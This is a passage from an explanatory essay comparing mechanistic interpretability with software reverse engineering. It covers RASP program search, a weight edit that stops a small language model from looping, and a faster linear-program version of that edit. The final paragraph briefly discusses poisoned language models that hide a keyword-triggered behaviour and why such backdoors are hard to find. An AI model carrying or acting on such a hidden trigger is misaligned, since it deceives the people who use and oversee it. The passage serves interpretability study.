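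The choice of language also limits what the method can find. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s takes one line of Python, `text.count("1") % 2 == 0`, but it is awkward for a transformer, which has no loop and computes averages. Theorists have conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs whenever a task has a short RASP program. If they are right, a task on which transformers consistently fail to generalize has no such program, and a method that searches for one will fail. The network could still have some other compact description, perhaps with separate rules for different lengths.

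The failures therefore show only that the method found no short, accurate D-RASP program. Researchers could learn how often it misses an existing program by running it on networks with a known algorithm but ordinary-looking weights, such as those Baker trained to imitate Tracr's networks step by step.

### Looking for the part that matters

People who reverse engineer software seldom try to recover the whole program. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda interviewed one of them, Itay Yona, and published notes of the call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona explained that turning a binary completely back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the goal, is rarely the aim and would be a massive waste of time. A binary may be hundreds of megabytes long, and the skill lies in finding the part that matters while translating as few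 instructions as possible.

Yona gives the example of getting past the serial number check in Photoshop. A wrong number makes a window pop up, and a program can only open a window by calling the operating system. The analyst runs Photoshop in a debugger that stops at every such call, enters a wrong number, and sees which call opened the window. The list of functions in progress at that point leads back to the check, so the analyst doesn't have to read the rest of Photoshop.

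According to Yona, beginners trace every variable, while experts guess what a piece of code is for and read closely only where it matters. Experts rely on telltale patterns, such as code that receives image files and multiplies many fractional numbers, which is probably decompressing the images. They also ask how a programmer would have solved the problem.

The lack of a source program matters most here, because an analyst of a network has no programmer's intentions to guess at and must rely on knowledge of what training tends to produce, which is still limited. Yona also pointed out that software stores its inputs in standard formats, while finding out how a network represents something takes a lot of work. Nanda proposes training a toy model on the behavior of interest, working out its mechanism, and searching the large model for the same pattern. A match would only be a clue, since the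 large model may use another method.

Astra's repair of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B shows how far one can get without a full program. The model kept repeating itself, and 93 percent of its answers to a set of math problems reached the length limit. As Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains, Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It averaged the residual stream over each group, and the difference gave a direction *u* in which the activations move when the model loops. It then changed the columns $w_j$ of the matrix that writes an MLP layer's output:

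$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

With α = 1, a column no longer writes along *u*. With α = 6, a column that used to add 1 unit along *u* now adds −5 units, which pushes the model away from looping. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers, which changed only 0.016 percent of the model's weights. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell to 33 percent, and the math score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

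The edit removed an obstacle without making the model better at mathematics. When Astra tried to improve a model that rarely loops, the score hardly changed. According to the Turing researchers, another critic found that the gain for Qwen also shrinks sharply with other text-generation settings. Goedecke thinks a competent researcher would have made the repair the same way, and compares it to patching a compiled binary.

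Barry showed that most of the work did not need a language model. Astra spent about eight hours finding which columns to change and by how much. Barry wrote this choice as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, to find the smallest change that pushes the model away from *u* on looping text and has almost no effect on productive text. Solving it took minutes, and the solution changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit. On the same math problems, the model scored 51.7 percent with Barry's solution, compared with 50.9 percent with Astra's edit in Barry's tests.

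Astra and Barry found a place where they could stop the model from looping, but they did not recover a program, and the direction *u* does not explain why the looping starts. Someone could similarly disable Photoshop's serial number check without learning how it validates a number. A partial decompilation would turn the relevant part of the model into readable steps. Researchers have done this for one part of an image network. Olah describes how they studied its curve-detecting neurons closely enough to rewrite that circuit from scratch, although nobody had written a curve detector for the network to learn from.

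Yona's approach starts from something visible, such as a pop-up window, and Astra started from a model that repeated itself. The poisoned models behave normally until someone enters the keyword, so they have no such starting point. Olah suggests understanding small portions of a network rigorously and working outwards from them. This doesn't require a visible symptom, but it would expose a hidden trigger only once the analysis reached the part of the network that responds to it.
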